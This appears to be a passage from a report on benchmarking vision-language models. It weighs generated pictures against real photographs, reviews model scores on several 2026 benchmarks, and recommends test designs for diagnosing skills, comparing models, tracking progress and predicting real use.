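Pawlonka and colleagues asked four VLMs to pick the right concept for generated pictures and real photographs from 2, 4, 8 or 16 options. Accuracy fell in a similar way for both as the number of options grew, and they take this as support for using generated pictures. But nearly every multiple-choice test gets harder with more options, so the two accuracy curves would have similar shapes even if the pictures and photographs were quite different as tests. The difference in accuracy at each number of options is better evidence.

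*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) directly compares models' scores on generated pictures and real photographs. It is a benchmark about everyday culture in 16 regions, in which a model has to say which region a pictured food, sport or custom belongs to. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated its 4,916 pictures. Tan, Zheng and colleagues gave the image model the name of the region, which is the correct answer, so it could have added flags or other giveaways. That doesn't seem to have raised scores much, because models did 1.7 percent worse on the generated pictures than on real photographs that people had selected. This small average difference could still hide larger differences for particular regions, because errors could cancel out if the image model draws, say, Spanish food well and Assamese food badly.

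The remaining option is to alter existing items. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took public exam puzzles and changed the shapes, numbers or orientation but kept the rule. This takes little effort and preserves a human author's idea of a good question. But a model that has memorized the original can reuse its rule. The changes can also make an item easier or harder, as probably happened with the geometry questions in DynaSolidGeo.

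A program can imitate an image more closely when people also make the real version with software. Scientists draw plasmid maps and family trees of species this way, so Lau and colleagues included some generated ones, along with some generated gels, after experts confirmed that they looked realistic. A generated bar chart or software screenshot can also be nearly identical to a real one. A photo of a crumpled receipt, taken at an angle under a lamp, is much harder to imitate.

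### Leading models in late 2026

Models have improved very quickly on naturalistic tests. In August 2026, the best models on VIALS, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5 percent, or under 17 percent counting only tasks they got right in all three runs. By November, on a rerun of the same 161 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon got 64 percent right in all three runs and GPT-6 Astra got 63 percent, a difference of two tasks.

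Better models are only part of the reason. In August, each model received only the image and the question, while in November, it could also enlarge the image and measure it with code. Neither group ran the same model with and without these tools, so their effect is unknown, but o3's gain on the rotation puzzles suggests that it could be large. More inspection isn't always better. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent to Sol's 59.

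Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether a model can produce an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. The score depends mainly on whether the right rooms connect. Random plans score 0, and a perfect plan scores 1. GPT-5.5, which led when the benchmark came out in May 2026, now scores 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, the same as people, although the people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments.

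Scores on long documents look much lower, partly because of how evaluators grade answers. In GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, a task counts as passed only if the answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently, would pass about a third of the tasks.

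In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), made by Google DeepMind, models turn drawings, schematics and scans into reports or spreadsheets. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57 percent. That figure is hard to read as the share of the job completed, because it counts only the harder criteria, which the builders wrote to tell strong models apart.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8 percent on the generated rotation puzzles, close to the human score of 93.3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about twice as many of Shi and colleagues' dense synthetic scenes right as a GPT-6.1 model did. But Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol are only one point apart on VIALS-AA, which uses laboratory images, so a large gap on generated scenes may not appear on laboratory images, at least when the models have tools.

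Each test has its own scoring rule, so the gap between a model and people is a better basis for comparing tests than the raw score. By that measure, the best model matches people on apartment photographs, while GPT-5.6 Sol is still 8.5 points behind them at rotating simple figures. It is therefore wrong to say that models have mastered generated pictures but still fail on real ones.

### Which kind to use

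| Purpose | Main test | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a skill | Generated items that change one factor at a time | 100 or more staged photographs of the same scenes |
| Comparing models | New naturalistic items from the intended field | Generated items with rules kept out of the public code |
| Tracking progress | Fresh sets from an unchanged generator | A private naturalistic set, run rarely |
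| Predicting use | The user's own unpublished documents or photographs | Generated versions of the cases that failed |

Generated items are the best tool for diagnosing a model's errors. If a model miscounts blurred pieces, the builder can vary the blur to find the level at which the errors start, which no collection of found photographs allows. The staged photographs show whether the model has the same weakness on photographs of real pieces.

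A comparison of models should use the kind of material they will work on, because the VRIQ ranking reversed when the pictures changed. It should also give every model the same tools and number of attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the VIALS tasks in at least one of three runs, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45 percent in all three and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent. A laboratory that needs dependable readings should look at the scores for all three runs.

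Tracking progress over several years requires a test that stays equally hard and doesn't leak. An unchanged generator with new seeds can provide one, but developers can still train models on the same kind of task. If scores on the generator rise while scores on the private naturalistic set stay flat, developers have probably trained on the generator or something like it.

Someone who only wants to know whether a model can read their company's invoices should test it on those invoices. With 200 of them, a measured accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. No public benchmark, whether its images are generated or real, will give as good an estimate, because none contains the company's invoices.

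If the model does well on generated invoices and badly on the real ones, the builder can use the generator to help find the reason. The builder can make the generated pages more like the real ones one step at a time, first adding scanner noise, then a slight tilt, then handwriting in the margin, and see which step lowers the score.
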